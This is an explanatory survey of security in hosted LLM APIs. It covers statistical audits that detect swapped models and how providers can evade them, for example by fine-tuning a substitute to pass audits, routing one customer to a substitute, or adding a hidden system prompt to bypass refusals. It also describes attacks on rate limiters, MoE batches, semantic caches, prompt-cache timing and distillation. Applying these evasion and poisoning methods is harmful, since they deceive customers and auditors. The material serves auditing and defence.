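The test's false alarm rate is the probability that it flags an honest API, and its power is the probability that it flags an API that has swapped the model. Auditors usually fix the false alarm rate first, often at 5%, and then look for the test with the most power for a given number of requests. A power figure means little without the false alarm rate, because a test that flagged every API would have 100% power but be useless.

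The auditor also has to know P_spec. If the claimed model is open, anyone with enough hardware can download the weights and generate as many answers as they like. If it is closed, the auditor has to get answers from the developer's official API.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a test that later studies often use as a baseline. It collects several answers to each prompt from the API and from the claimed model, then measures the distance between the two sets with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

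MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two answers from the claimed model, y and y′ are two answers from the API, and E means the average over many such pairs. The function k measures how alike two answers are. Gao and colleagues got the best results by counting the positions where both answers have the same token.

Suppose two answers from the claimed model match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two answers from the API match at 14, and an answer from the claimed model matches one from the API at 10. Then MMD² is 12 + 14 − 20 = 6. If the API served the claimed model, all three averages would be about the same and the result would be close to zero. To test whether chance could explain a result of 6, the auditor can pool the answers, split them randomly into two sets many times, and recalculate the statistic each time. If fewer than 5% of the splits give a result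 at least as large as the real one, the auditor flags the API.

In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised copies and watermarked copies, whose text carries a hidden statistical pattern. It did much worse with 16-bit copies of 32-bit models, which differ very little from the originals. When one model replaced another, the test caught every pair except some within the Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

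In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served four of Meta's Llama models. Because many providers run models at 16-bit precision, the researchers flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision model and the 16-bit one. They flagged 11, and each audit cost less than $1. The answers from one company's Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. They were also less varied than the original's, which a change of settings could cause, so the result doesn't prove that the company swapped the model.

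### Ranking one answer among many

The MMD test sends the same prompt several times, which a provider might notice. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) need only one API answer per prompt for the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. They send 100 ordinary user prompts to the API and run the claimed model on their own hardware 100 times per prompt.

Every answer then gets a score. At each position, the claimed model ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that the answer contains, so an answer full of unlikely words scores high. The auditor compares the score of the API's answer with the scores of the 100 local ones:

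u = (L + R × E) / 100

L is the number of local answers that score lower than the API answer, E is the number that tie with it, and R is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks the ties. An API answer that scores higher than 73 local answers, with no ties, has a u of 0.73.

If the API serves the claimed model, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If it serves another model, the values tend to bunch together, for example near 1 if the other model often picks words that the claimed model finds unlikely. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven they are:

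ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − u₍ᵢ₎]²

Here n is the number of prompts and u₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value. The auditor flags the API if ω² is larger than chance would explain.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of answers affected by a swap from none to all, and averaged each test's power over that range. A test that only guessed would average about 0.05, its false alarm rate. For 4-bit copies of three small open models, the rank test's average power ranged from 0.39 to 0.64, and it beat the MMD test each time. It averaged at least 0.86 when a provider had secretly added a system prompt designed to get around the model's refusals. But for 8-bit copies of two of the three models it averaged 0.05, no better than guessing.

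The same researchers tried both methods on commercial APIs. The rank test flagged Llama 3.2 3B in at least 96% of trials at two hosting companies. The MMD test flagged Mistral 7B at Hugging Face in every trial because of a formatting problem. The API left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. After the researchers put the space back, the test flagged only 21% of trials.

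### Comparing token probabilities

Some APIs return the log-probability of each token, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. An auditor with the claimed model's weights can run the same text through a local copy and compare the two values:

Δ = log P_API(token) − log P_local(token)

If the API reports a probability of 0.62 for a token and the local copy gives it 0.80, Δ is about −0.25. With identical weights, Δ should be close to zero. Log-probabilities provide much more information than the text alone, because the text shows only which token the model picked, not how likely that token was.

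Cai and colleagues judged this comparison the strongest of the software methods they examined, but their experiment measured how stable the values are, not how often the comparison catches a swap. The values differed slightly between two types of GPU and between serving programs, even for the first few tokens of an answer, so an auditor has to decide how large a difference to tolerate.

Access to log-probabilities is a bigger problem. In March 2025, seven of the 11 services the researchers checked returned log-probabilities for at least one token at each position. Anthropic, Mistral, Nebius and Amazon's Bedrock returned none. A dishonest provider can stop returning them, and a customer who has only the text must then use the other tests.

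Checking for identical answers is not a reliable substitute for log-probabilities, even if the auditor tells the model always to pick the likeliest token, which should make the same model give the same answer every time. Cai and colleagues tried this with 100 questions and two open models. The APIs' answers never exactly matched the ones the researchers generated themselves, probably because of small differences in hardware and software.

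### How a provider can hide a swap

Cai and colleagues also tested how well a provider could avoid detection. The simplest way is to use a substitute very similar to the claimed model. A classifier that could tell different models apart about 98% of the time was right only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, when the substitute was a quantised copy of the claimed model. Standard exams didn't help much either. On a broad test of knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%.

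Asking the model for its name is even less reliable. A quantised copy gives the same name as the original, and a hidden system prompt can tell a different model to claim to be Llama. Providers can also hide the temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. A poor exam score could then come from a high temperature or from a weaker model, and the customer couldn't tell which.

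A provider can also train the substitute model to pass audits. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, developed a way to fine-tune one model to imitate another's fingerprint. Their altered models passed four different audits and remained useful for ordinary work, but the researchers lacked the computing power to try the method on the largest models.

Sending a random share of requests to a cheaper model requires no training. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of answers from an 8-bit copy of a large Llama model and the rest from the original, the MMD test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, the same as its false alarm rate.

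### Why a partial swap is so hard to detect

Let r be the share of answers that come from the substitute. The customer then receives answers from the mixture:

Q = (1 − r)P_spec + rP_alt

The MMD test effectively compares averages. Each answer has certain features, such as which token is in which position, and the test looks at the average of those features. Call the averages m_spec for the claimed model and m_alt for the substitute. The difference between the mixture and the claimed model is:

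(1 − r)m_spec + r·m_alt − m_spec = r(m_alt − m_spec)

So the difference shrinks in proportion to r, and MMD², which is the square of the difference, shrinks in proportion to r². The random error in the auditor's estimate of MMD² falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of answers. For the test to have the same power, N × r² has to stay constant, so N grows as 1/r².

If 250 answers are enough to catch a full swap, a 10% swap (r = 0.1) takes about 100 times as many, or 25,000, and a 1% swap takes about 2.5 million. The rank test has the same problem. Zhu and colleagues showed that the number of answers it needs is inversely proportional to ω², which also measures a squared difference.

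The most expensive Wikipedia audit by Gao and colleagues cost $0.14, so 100 times as many answers would have cost about $14. The bigger obstacle may be that the provider would notice 25,000 requests more easily than 250, and could change its routing before the auditor had finished.

### Counting surprising answers

Swapping the model for only a few answers barely changes the average, but each of those answers may look very unusual. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) looks for them individually.

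Their method first measures how surprising each answer is to the claimed model. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so an unlikely token has a high surprisal. At every position, the model's probabilities also imply an expected surprisal and a variance. Adding these up over the whole answer gives a standard score:

z = (total surprisal − total expected surprisal) / √(total variance)

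For example, if an answer has a total surprisal of 66 and the model's probabilities imply an expected total of 45 with a standard deviation of 6, then z is (66 − 45)/6 = 3.5.

An honest provider that uses a higher temperature would make all the answers more surprising. The auditor therefore recalculates the scores at temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and picks the one at which they add up to almost zero. This removes most of a shift that affects every answer, but answers from a different model should still stand out. The auditor counts the answers with a z above 3 and flags the API if there are too many. To set the limit, the researchers ran the claimed model in 16 to 19 configurations that an honest provider might use, and chose a limit that would cause false alarms at most 5% of the time in each.

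Mei and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, two open models that many companies offer through OpenRouter. Among 26 endpoints that appeared honest from their documentation and a short check, the highest false alarm rate was 6.9%. To measure power, the researchers mixed real API answers from substitute models with answers they had generated from the claimed model. They used short answers of up to 30 tokens and longer ones of up to 400. The table gives the power for some of these mixtures.

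| Claimed model and length of answers | Substitute | 5% swapped, 200 requests | 10% swapped, 100 requests | 10% swapped, 200 requests | 10% swapped, 400 requests | 25% swapped, 200 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | Qwen3.6-27B from another provider | 9% | 19% | 33% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.6-27B from another provider | 19% | 41% | 69% | 93% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.6-27B from the developer | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
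| Qwen3.8-27B, short | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, short | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 29% | 56% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, long | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 95% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With 200 requests and 10% of answers swapped, the median power over all 16 combinations of substitute and test was 99%. In the main tests with short answers, the researchers gave versions of the MMD and rank tests the same number of API requests and set their limits over the same honest configurations, and both had zero power. This is partly because a limit high enough to allow for every honest configuration also hides a small shift in the average.

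API-TAIL can do better than the 1/r² rule because it doesn't rely on the average. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* has a theorem that explains why. Suppose the claimed model almost never produces an answer above the cut-off, and the substitute does so with probability q. To see at least one such answer with probability 1 − δ, the auditor needs about this many requests:

N = ln(1/δ) / (r × q)

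With q = 0.5 and a 5% chance of missing the swap, detecting a full swap takes six requests and detecting a 10% swap takes 60. The number grows as 1/r, so the auditor needs ten times as many requests for the 10% swap instead of 100 times as many. If the two models' answers overlap too much, no such cut-off exists and the number grows as 1/r² again.

The test is most likely to miss an older version of the same model, which a dishonest provider has good reason to use as a substitute. Answers from the newest and previous versions of Qwen overlap a lot, so text from the previous version was often unsurprising under the new one. For short answers in the first row of the table, the auditor needed at least eight surprising answers to flag the API, but only about 20 of the 200 came from the substitute. For long answers from the developer's own platform, the test's power never exceeded 7%, even with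 400 requests and a quarter of the answers swapped.

### Testing a closed model

API-TAIL and the rank test require the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use them to check a relay that claims to serve GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Outsiders have to compare the relay's answers with answers from the official API instead.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, do this with questions that have only a few possible answers, such as asking the model to choose a letter, number or colour. Models aren't very random when they make such choices, and each has its own favourites. The researchers send five questions 50 times each and count the answers. For each question, they compare the counts with those from the official API, using the chi-squared statistic:

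χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

They then combine the five results in a way that gives most weight to the questions with the clearest differences.

The researchers collected answers from 16 models, most of them through their developers' own APIs, and tested all 240 ways of selling one as another. For the four models they examined in more detail, at least 99.5% of decisions were correct at 250 requests. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. The auditor can reuse the reference answers, which took 5,000 requests and less than $1 per model to collect.

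These were full swaps, with every request going to the substitute. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* tested partial swaps among 17 models on OpenRouter by asking for random digits and similar strings. When 30% of answers were swapped, a test using 80 requests detected the swap 85% of the time on average, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. The 85% average excludes 54 of the 272 model pairs that the researchers already knew were hard to tell apart, many of them closely related models.

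Tests like these can find a dishonest relay because the official API gives the auditor an independent reference. They are much less useful if an intruder has compromised the developer's own gateway, since the reference answers pass through it too. If the intruder swapped the model for everyone, the reference answers would also come from the substitute, and the test would find no difference. An auditor could compare today's answers with ones saved before the suspected attack, or with answers from the same model on another company's cloud platform. However, any difference could have a legitimate cause, since developers change their services and the two platforms may use different hardware and settings.

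### When an honest provider looks dishonest

An honest provider may choose its own temperature, hardware, system prompt and numerical precision, all of which can change a model's answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* compared companies that served the same open model through OpenRouter and could tell them apart in 14 of 15 pairs. The researchers attribute this to quantisation and differences in the low-level software. At least some customers were therefore getting a slightly different model from the one they might have expected, though the companies had not necessarily swapped in another model.

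Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, examined tests of coding services by running the open model Qwen3.5-27B in nine configurations that an honest provider might use. When they switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, the MMD test, the rank test and the random-string test flagged the honest service every time. Three of the honest configurations changed the model's behaviour more than did three alterations to its weights, which included 4-bit quantisation and the removal of its refusals. An auditor can't solve this by tolerating larger differences, because a limit high enough to pass the honest configurations would also pass the altered models.

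Sending more requests causes more false alarms, because a test with enough data will eventually detect any real difference, including a harmless one. When Lu and colleagues compared honest services against a single standard configuration, increasing the test from one batch of tasks to four raised the average false alarm rate from 23.7% to 37%.

*AgentProv* (2026) studies the same problem in services for agents, where a provider's own system prompt can make an honest service fail a test of its text. It offers the model several tools that could solve a task and records which one the model picks. But a system prompt can change these choices too. In tests by Lu and colleagues, this method wrongly flagged 20% of honest services even in their default configuration.

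It is better to list the configurations that a provider may use, compute a p-value for each, and flag the service only if the largest is at most 0.05, meaning that no listed configuration explains its answers. For Qwen3.5-27B, this cut the false alarm rate of the researchers' own measurements from 68.6% to 1.4%. Lu and colleagues then combined several kinds of evidence, including how the model approached coding tasks and how it answered separate test questions. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the full method caught 97% of substitutes on average. It had the most trouble with blends of a model and its predecessor.

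Five of the tested models were closed, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and the researchers reached them through a commercial gateway. The results therefore show that the method can distinguish the services sold under those names, but they can't show that the gateway was serving the genuine models.

The list of honest configurations also has to be right. Mei and colleagues found that Qwen's developer appeared to use a setting that discourages repetition. When they left such settings off their list, the false alarm rate for the developer's own endpoint rose from 3.5% to 26.9%. A longer list prevents such mistakes but gives a dishonest provider more ways to make a substitute look normal. Providers could help by publishing their settings, but in 2024 Gao and colleagues found that only two of the nine companies they tested disclosed changes that could affect a model's answers.

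### A swap aimed at one customer

The calculations so far assume that r is the same for the auditor as for everyone else, but the router can make r depend on the prompt, the customer's account or earlier requests.

A provider could easily recognise the five multiple-choice questions and send them to the real model, especially when someone asks each of them 50 times. The rank test and API-TAIL use ordinary conversations, which are harder to pick out. Zhu and colleagues didn't test their method against a provider that knew how it worked, though, and such a provider might send the real model only the prompts on which the substitute's answers were likely to reveal the swap.

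Ordinary prompts don't help if the routing depends on the account. Suppose an intruder sends all of one company's requests to a weaker model, but no one else's. Then r is 1 for that company and 0 for an outside auditor. The auditor receives only answers from P_spec, so the chance of flagging the API is the false alarm rate, whether the auditor sends 200 requests or 2 million.

The company itself is in a much better position, because a full swap is the easiest kind to detect. If it uses an open model, it can run API-TAIL on prompts and answers it has already saved. This sends no test traffic through the router, so the intruder can't recognise the test. For a closed model, the company could send the same prompts from its usual account and from a new account under another name, then compare the answers. This would work only if the intruder didn't know about the second account and both accounts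 had the same settings.

### What a positive result proves

Even a good test produces many false alarms if swaps are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 endpoints serve a swapped model, and an auditor tests them all with 70% power and a 5% false alarm rate. The auditor would flag 35 of the swapped endpoints and about 48 of the other 950. More than half of the flags would be wrong, so the auditor should repeat the test with new requests before accusing anyone.

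If the result holds up, the auditor knows that the API's answers differ from the reference. Miao and colleagues note that their test can't tell a swapped model from a hidden system prompt, an added search tool or another change to the service. Some tests can suggest which model is answering, but only from a set of known models. Zhang and colleagues, who used the MMD test in their audit of shadow APIs, warn that passing it doesn't certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

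None of these methods can identify who caused the difference. A dishonest relay or supplier, an intruder at an honest company, and an accident like Anthropic's routing error can all produce the same answers.

The auditor can narrow down the cause of a mismatch by sending the same prompts through the relay and directly to the provider. If only the relay's answers differ from the reference, the cause is probably the relay or the way it calls the provider. Finding out whether an operator, a supplier or an intruder was responsible requires records from inside the service, such as the history of its routing table.

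## Rate limiters, batch schedulers and caches

A rate limiter counts requests, a batch scheduler orders them, and a cache detects repeated ones. An attacker who compromises one of these components may never see a prompt, but may still control which customers are served and which are charged. Caches can also leak information to ordinary customers without a break-in.

### Counting with a token bucket

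Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes spend limits, which cap an organisation's monthly spending, and rate limits, which cap its requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute for each model. Both apply to the whole organisation, however many API keys it has. An organisation in the Start tier can spend up to $500 a month and send Claude Fable 5.2 up to 500,000 input tokens a minute.

The company enforces its rate limits with a method known as a token bucket. Each account has a bucket that refills at a steady rate r until it reaches its capacity B. If the bucket held b tokens after the last request and s seconds have passed, it now holds:

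min(B, b + r × s)

If a request is larger than this, the limiter refuses it. Otherwise, the limiter subtracts the request's size and lets it through. An allowance of 500,000 tokens a minute is about 8,333 a second. Suppose that the bucket can hold one minute's allowance and that a coding agent sends requests of 100,000 tokens each:

| Time | Tokens in the bucket | What happens | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
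| 0 s | 500,000 | Four requests pass | 100,000 |
| 6 s | 150,000 | One request passes | 50,000 |
| 9 s | 75,000 | A request fails, and the agent has to wait 3 s | 75,000 |
| 12 s | 100,000 | The agent tries again and the request passes | 0 |

An attacker who controls the limiter can falsify the account's identifier, the size of the request and the settings B and r.

The attacker might start by raising their own r. Anthropic's Scale tier allows 4 million input tokens a minute for Fable 5.2, eight times as many as the Start tier. The attacker would still have to pay for the extra use, unless the provider calculates bills from the same counter and the attacker records every request as zero tokens. Mislabelling tokens as cached input would also help, because cached input is cheap and Anthropic doesn't count it towards Claude's rate limits.

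The attacker could also charge their requests to another customer. At the Start tier's maximum rate, Fable 5.2 takes in 500,000 tokens a minute and produces 100,000, which costs $8 a minute at list prices. A victim with a $500 cap would reach it in about an hour. The victim's requests would then fail until the start of the next month, unless it obtained a higher limit. The errors would seem to come from the victim's own heavy use, so its engineers would probably look for a bug in their software first.

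Usage counts also help a provider notice abuse, such as an account that suddenly sends millions of prompts to collect answers for training a rival model. Suppose an attacker sends 600 million input tokens in a day and spreads the charges evenly over 10,000 other accounts. Each account would be charged for 60,000 extra tokens, worth $0.48 at Fable's price, and the total billed would still match the total the GPU servers processed. If the attacker instead left the tokens out of the records, a daily comparison would show that the servers had processed more tokens than the accounts had used.

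All of this requires control of the limiter, or of the gateway that sends it account identifiers. A customer with an ordinary account can normally exhaust only their own organisation's quota. Relays weaken this separation because the provider may count a relay with thousands of customers as a single organisation. One heavy user can then use up the shared quota unless the relay sets its own limits.

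An attacker with an ordinary account can sometimes take control of the limiter. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes three flaws that together let a low-privilege user become an administrator of the gateway and run code on its server. The first flaw, according to The Hacker News (2026), was that when a user created a key and listed the functions it could use, LiteLLM stored the list without checking it against the user's role. An administrator can set other users' spending caps, so an employee, or an outsider with a stolen login, could have changed everyone's limits. LiteLLM's developers released the complete fix in May 2026.

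### Who waits in the queue

Older servers ran a fixed batch of requests until the longest answer was finished. Current servers use continuous batching, in which the scheduler removes finished requests and admits waiting ones after every step.

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, tested how well this protects other users. They ran the open model Qwen3-8B on vLLM and made between half and three-quarters of the requests hostile, using prompts that provoke extremely long answers. Normal users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token.

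Attacking the server's memory worked better. Each running request keeps intermediate results in GPU memory, and these grow with every token. If there isn't enough room for the request at the front of the queue, the requests behind it may have to wait, even those small enough to fit. The attack first fills the memory with long answers, then adds short requests that push the server just past its limit. The server has to evict a request and later restore or recompute its results, which can take far more work than generating the few tokens the attacker paid for. The wait for a first token rose to as much as 742 times its normal length.

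Wang and colleagues needed only an ordinary account for this attack, because they estimated how full the memory was from the pauses between tokens in the answers to their own requests. The attack would be harder at a large provider that spreads traffic over many servers and limits each account, unless the attacker had also lifted their own quota.

An attacker who controls the scheduler can delay requests without filling any memory. In vLLM, for example, the attacker could give one customer the lowest priority and leave everyone else's priority unchanged. If that customer sends 0.1% of the traffic, delaying each of its requests by two seconds raises the average wait by only two milliseconds. Longer delays would make the customer's software time out, denying service to that one company. The provider would have to track waiting times separately for each account to notice.

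### Sharing a batch with an attacker

The scheduler also decides whose requests run together. One request's answer shouldn't depend on the others in its batch, but sometimes it does.

Many large models use a mixture of experts, in which some layers contain several smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Some implementations limit how many tokens an expert can take from one batch:

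limit = k × C × N / n

Here N is the number of tokens in the batch, n is the number of experts, k is the number of experts per token, and C sets how much room there is for uneven demand. Once an expert is full, further tokens skip it or go to another.

*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) used this to change another user's answer. The victim asked Mixtral-8×7B, an open model with eight experts per layer, to solve 1+1. The attacker controlled the seven other requests in the batch and placed the victim's last. Each request had 12 tokens, so the batch had N = 96 tokens. With k = 2 and C = 1.6, each expert could take 38 tokens. The attacker made random changes to the seven requests until they filled one expert. A token from the victim's request then missed that expert, and the most likely answer changed from 2 to 1.

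A compromised scheduler could control how requests are grouped and ordered, as this attack requires, but an ordinary customer can't choose which requests share their batch. The attacker also had to see the probabilities of the victim's possible answers. The attack failed when the victim's request came first, or when each expert could take at least half of the batch's tokens. Mixtral doesn't limit the tokens each expert can take by default, so Hayes and colleagues added a limit, and they expected one this small to harm longer answers. Their result therefore doesn't apply to Mixtral as released, and it applies to other models only if they limit their experts similarly.

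*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes how an attacker could use the same weakness to read a prompt. If the attacker's request shares a batch with the victim's, the attacker can check a guess at the victim's whole prompt with two queries. The number of queries needed to recover an unknown prompt grows in proportion to V × M², where V is the model's vocabulary size and M is the prompt's length. For a vocabulary of 32,000 and a prompt of 100 tokens, V × M² is 320 million. The attacker also needs a local copy of the model, and the attack targets a particular routing method that drops tokens.

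Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, showed that an attacker who can change a model's architecture can steal and control the answers of other users in the same batch. An attacker confined to the token-only tier can't make that change. But the researchers also found more than 200 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that leaked information between requests by accident. The cause was dynamic quantisation, which reduces the precision of numbers using a scale based on the current data.

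On many current systems, changing the batch size can alter a model's answer, even if the model always picks the likeliest token. This happens because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. GPU programs often change the order of addition when the batch size changes.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines reports sending a large Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the problem is worst in reasoning models, where a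 small early difference can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

Changing the batch size doesn't pass any text between requests. An attacker who controls only the batch size can change an answer where two words are almost equally likely, but can't easily choose the result. Changing the tokens would be simpler in a scheduler that holds them, as vLLM's does.

Batch-invariant programs always add the numbers in the same order. When Thinking Machines used them, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, they increased the time to produce 1,000 answers from 26 seconds to 42. vLLM and SGLang support this approach, but *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that the slowdown is why operators use it mainly for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) instead proposes padding the work to standard sizes so that faster programs also give repeatable results.

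Many hosted models probably still give answers that depend slightly on how busy the server is. This is hard for a customer to confirm. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) notes that repeated requests to a hosted service show that the output changes, but not which part of the system caused the change.

### Poisoned answer caches

An answer cache stores finished answers as text, usually in the gateway or the application. If a new question matches an old one, the software returns the old answer without running the model. An attention-state cache stays on the servers that hold the weights. It holds intermediate results that let a server skip the opening part of a prompt if it has already processed the same text, but the model still generates a new answer.

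An intruder at the gateway can edit an answer cache directly. At the furniture shop, the intruder could store a promise of automatic refunds up to £500 as the answer to "Can I get my money back?" Every customer who asked would receive that promise until the entry expired, even after the intruder lost access. Comparing each answer with the model servers' latest output wouldn't help, because the servers produce nothing when an answer comes from the cache. The shop's provider would have to trace each stored answer back to the request that first generated it.

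An attacker with an ordinary account can also poison some answer caches. A semantic cache uses an embedding model to turn each question into a list of numbers, and treats two questions as the same if their lists are similar enough. For example, it should match "Can I return a table?" with "How do I send back a table?"

*From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can also make a cache match unrelated questions. The attacker writes a prompt that makes the model give a harmful answer, then adds words chosen to make the prompt's embedding resemble that of a common question. The cache stores the harmful answer and returns it to the next person who asks the common question.

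The researchers tested 50 ordinary questions on GPTCache, an open-source answer cache. On average, the cache retrieved a planted entry for 86.9% of the questions, and the answer showed the planted behaviour for 81.1%. Semantic caching retrieved planted entries for 80.6% of questions on Amazon's Bedrock and 88.3% on Microsoft's Azure. In a case study with a trading agent, a user asked about market news and received a stored answer that ordered the sale of 5,000 shares.

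A loose matching rule saves more computation but causes mistakes even without an attacker. Let h be the share of questions that a stored answer matches, and g the share for which that answer would be correct. The share of matches that are wrong is at least:

1 − g/h

If h is 40% and g is 30%, at least a quarter of the matches are wrong.

Zhang and colleagues added a secret string to each question before computing its numbers, but this cut the share of successful matches by at most 21 percentage points. Giving each user a separate cache would prevent one user from poisoning another's answers, but it would save less computation because users couldn't share entries. *LaCache* (2026) reports a shared cache that blocked every attack in a test of one type of poisoning and ran about as fast as an unprotected cache.

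### What response times reveal

To find reusable attention states, serving programs compute a hash for each block of a prompt. As *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains, each hash also depends on the previous one:

h₀ = H(block 0)

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, block j)

Two prompts therefore share a hash for block 5 only if all their blocks from 0 to 5 match. If the hash doesn't include the customer's identity, one customer's prompt can speed up another's. The second customer can infer from an unusually fast reply that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

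Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. One of their accounts played the victim and sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, up to 25 times. A second account sent a prompt with the same first 95% and measured the time to the first token. The researchers collected 250 of these times and 250 for entirely new prompts, then calculated the largest gap between the two sets:

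D = maximum over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)]

F_hit(t) is the share of matching prompts that got a first token within t seconds, and F_miss(t) is the same share for new prompts. The test used a significance level of 10⁻⁸, so a false alarm was very unlikely.

The researchers found caching at eight providers. Seven of them, including OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, shared caches between unrelated customers. At OpenAI and Azure, this affected an embedding model. The chat models they tested from OpenAI and Anthropic shared caches only within an organisation, as the companies' documentation stated. After the researchers reported the sharing, at least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the study appeared.

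Using only ordinary accounts, Gu and colleagues could test whether somebody had sent a known text. They couldn't recover an unknown prompt word by word, because they couldn't reliably detect one extra matching token. Each guess also entered the cache, so a repeated guess could match the attacker's own earlier request.

### How relays bring the leak back

A provider can separate its customers' caches only if it can tell the customers apart. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) reports tests of OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks from November and December 2025. He found no cache sharing between accounts when he connected to the providers directly, but found it at all three when he went through OpenRouter, which sent every customer's requests with its own credentials. At Groq, every cross-account test that reported a count of cached tokens showed a match, while at OpenAI only 4.8% of requests did. The sharing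 disappeared when each customer supplied their own provider key. OpenRouter acknowledged his report and asked to see his code, but he received no further response after granting access.

Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, found that the problem was widespread. They tested five open-source gateways, including LiteLLM and New API, and none tied each customer to a separate provider credential by default. Their test used two customers, Alice and Bob, and the count of cached tokens that the provider reports:

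| Request | Cached tokens through a shared OpenAI credential |
|---|---|
| Alice sends a new prompt | 0 |
| Bob sends the same prompt | 1,408 |
| Alice sends it again | 1,408 |
| Bob sends an unrelated prompt | 0 |

The second row shows the leak, and the last shows that Bob doesn't get a match for just any prompt. All five gateways gave this result with OpenAI and a similar one with Anthropic. The researchers also examined 28 popular closed models on OpenRouter in the summer of 2026. They found sharing for 12 models. For one other, they found no sharing on the route they tested. Results for 11 were inconclusive, and they didn't test the remaining four.

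Sun and colleagues also recovered a short secret through one commercial relay. They planted a sequence of eight words, each chosen from four possibilities, and identified all eight. To allow for their own cache entries, they repeated each guess with a second prompt that the victim had never sent and looked for a difference of one token. The experiment took 258 requests. With 2,048 possibilities for each word, the same method would need 98,370. They found no commercial service where they could reliably recover arbitrary text.

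These attacks need only an ordinary relay account, and a match doesn't reveal which customer sent the prompt. An intruder who could also read the relay's usage records might be able to identify the customer. The intruder could send a confidential document, then check the records for another customer's request with a matching number of cached tokens.

Relays can't solve this just by creating more provider accounts. OpenAI separates caches by organisation and doesn't let customers create extra organisations themselves. Anthropic's direct API separates them by workspace and allows 100 workspaces per organisation, so a relay with more than 100 customers in one organisation has to put some of them in the same workspace.

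A better solution is for the relay to derive a secret label from each customer's identity and for the provider to keep a separate cache for each label. vLLM supports this, but none of the providers in the study offered it as a security guarantee. When the researchers put such labels in an OpenAI routing field, cache sharing stopped in all three trials. Fahey warns that this field only influences which server handles the request, so two customers' prompts could still go to the same server.

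Separate caches are expensive if every customer's agent starts with the same long public instructions. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, complete separation made input cost 2.29 to 3.14 times as much. Sharing the cache for the public instructions and separating everything after them added only 1.7% to 2.5% to the input cost. This separation still depends on the relay applying the labels correctly. An intruder at the relay's gateway could give two customers the same label, but would gain little because they could already read both customers' prompts.

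## How far captured text helps to copy the model

An attacker who controls only the gateway has no weights to copy, and no ordinary request makes the GPU servers send them. The attacker could still train an imitation on captured answers, or try to calculate some of the weights from those answers. An attacker who has also broken into a GPU server might be able to send stolen weights out through the gateway.

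### Training an imitation on other people's traffic

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the simplest version, the student learns to predict the teacher's answer to a prompt token by token. This produces a new model with its own weights. It may come close to the teacher on tasks like those in the training data but be much weaker on others.

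Any customer can collect prompts and answers, but a large collection takes many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 exchanges per account. An attacker who compromised a gateway that carries 500,000 exchanges a day could capture 16 million in 32 days. The customers would pay for those exchanges instead of the attacker, at a total of about $1.9 million at the list price of Claude Fable 5.2 if each exchange had 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

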